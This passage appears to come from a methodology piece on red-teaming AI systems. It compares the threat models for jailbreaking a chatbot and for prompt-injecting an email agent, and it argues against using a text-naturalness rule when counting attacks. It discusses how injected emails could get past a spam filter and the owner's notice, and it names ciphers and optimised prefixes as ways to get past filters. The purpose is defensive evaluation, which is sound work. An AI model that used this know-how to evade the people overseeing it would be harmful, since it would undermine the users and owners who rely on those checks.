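| **Access** | Sends messages and reads the replies | Sends emails but can't read the agent's replies |
| **Feedback** | An answer, a refusal or a block | Whether the contract arrives, plus practice on the attacker's own account |
| **Budget** | $5,000, one month and ten accounts | $5,000, one month and three emails to the owner |
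| **Must avoid** | Losing all ten accounts before getting the answers | The spam filter, and the owner noticing in time to stop the agent |

A naturalness rule would change only the last line. For the chatbot, it might add that no stretch of eight tokens may exceed the limit on unlikely pairs. The attacker would still have the same goal, money, accounts and knowledge, but the tester would count fewer attacks. Suppose testers find five role-plays that stay within the limit, and three ciphers and two optimised prefixes that exceed it. Under the rule, they would report only the five role-plays. If the developer blocks those, testers will find nothing in the next round, although a user could still send the other five attacks. If the company does filter prompts by this limit, the filter belongs in the description of the system, and testers should send all ten attacks through it.

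For the email agent, the naturalness rule would usually replace the condition about the owner, because people tend to use fluency as a stand-in for going unnoticed. The tester would then count an obvious order written in good English and reject a string that the owner would have ignored. Dropping the naturalness rule is safe only if the condition about the owner stays, because without either, the tester would count attacks that the owner would have stopped.

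A tester can measure that condition directly by showing the emails to people who use such an agent and recording how many intervene before it acts. This gives an estimate of q for each attack, whether or not the text is readable. If the agent handles mail overnight without asking for approval, nobody can intervene, and the tester can drop the condition.
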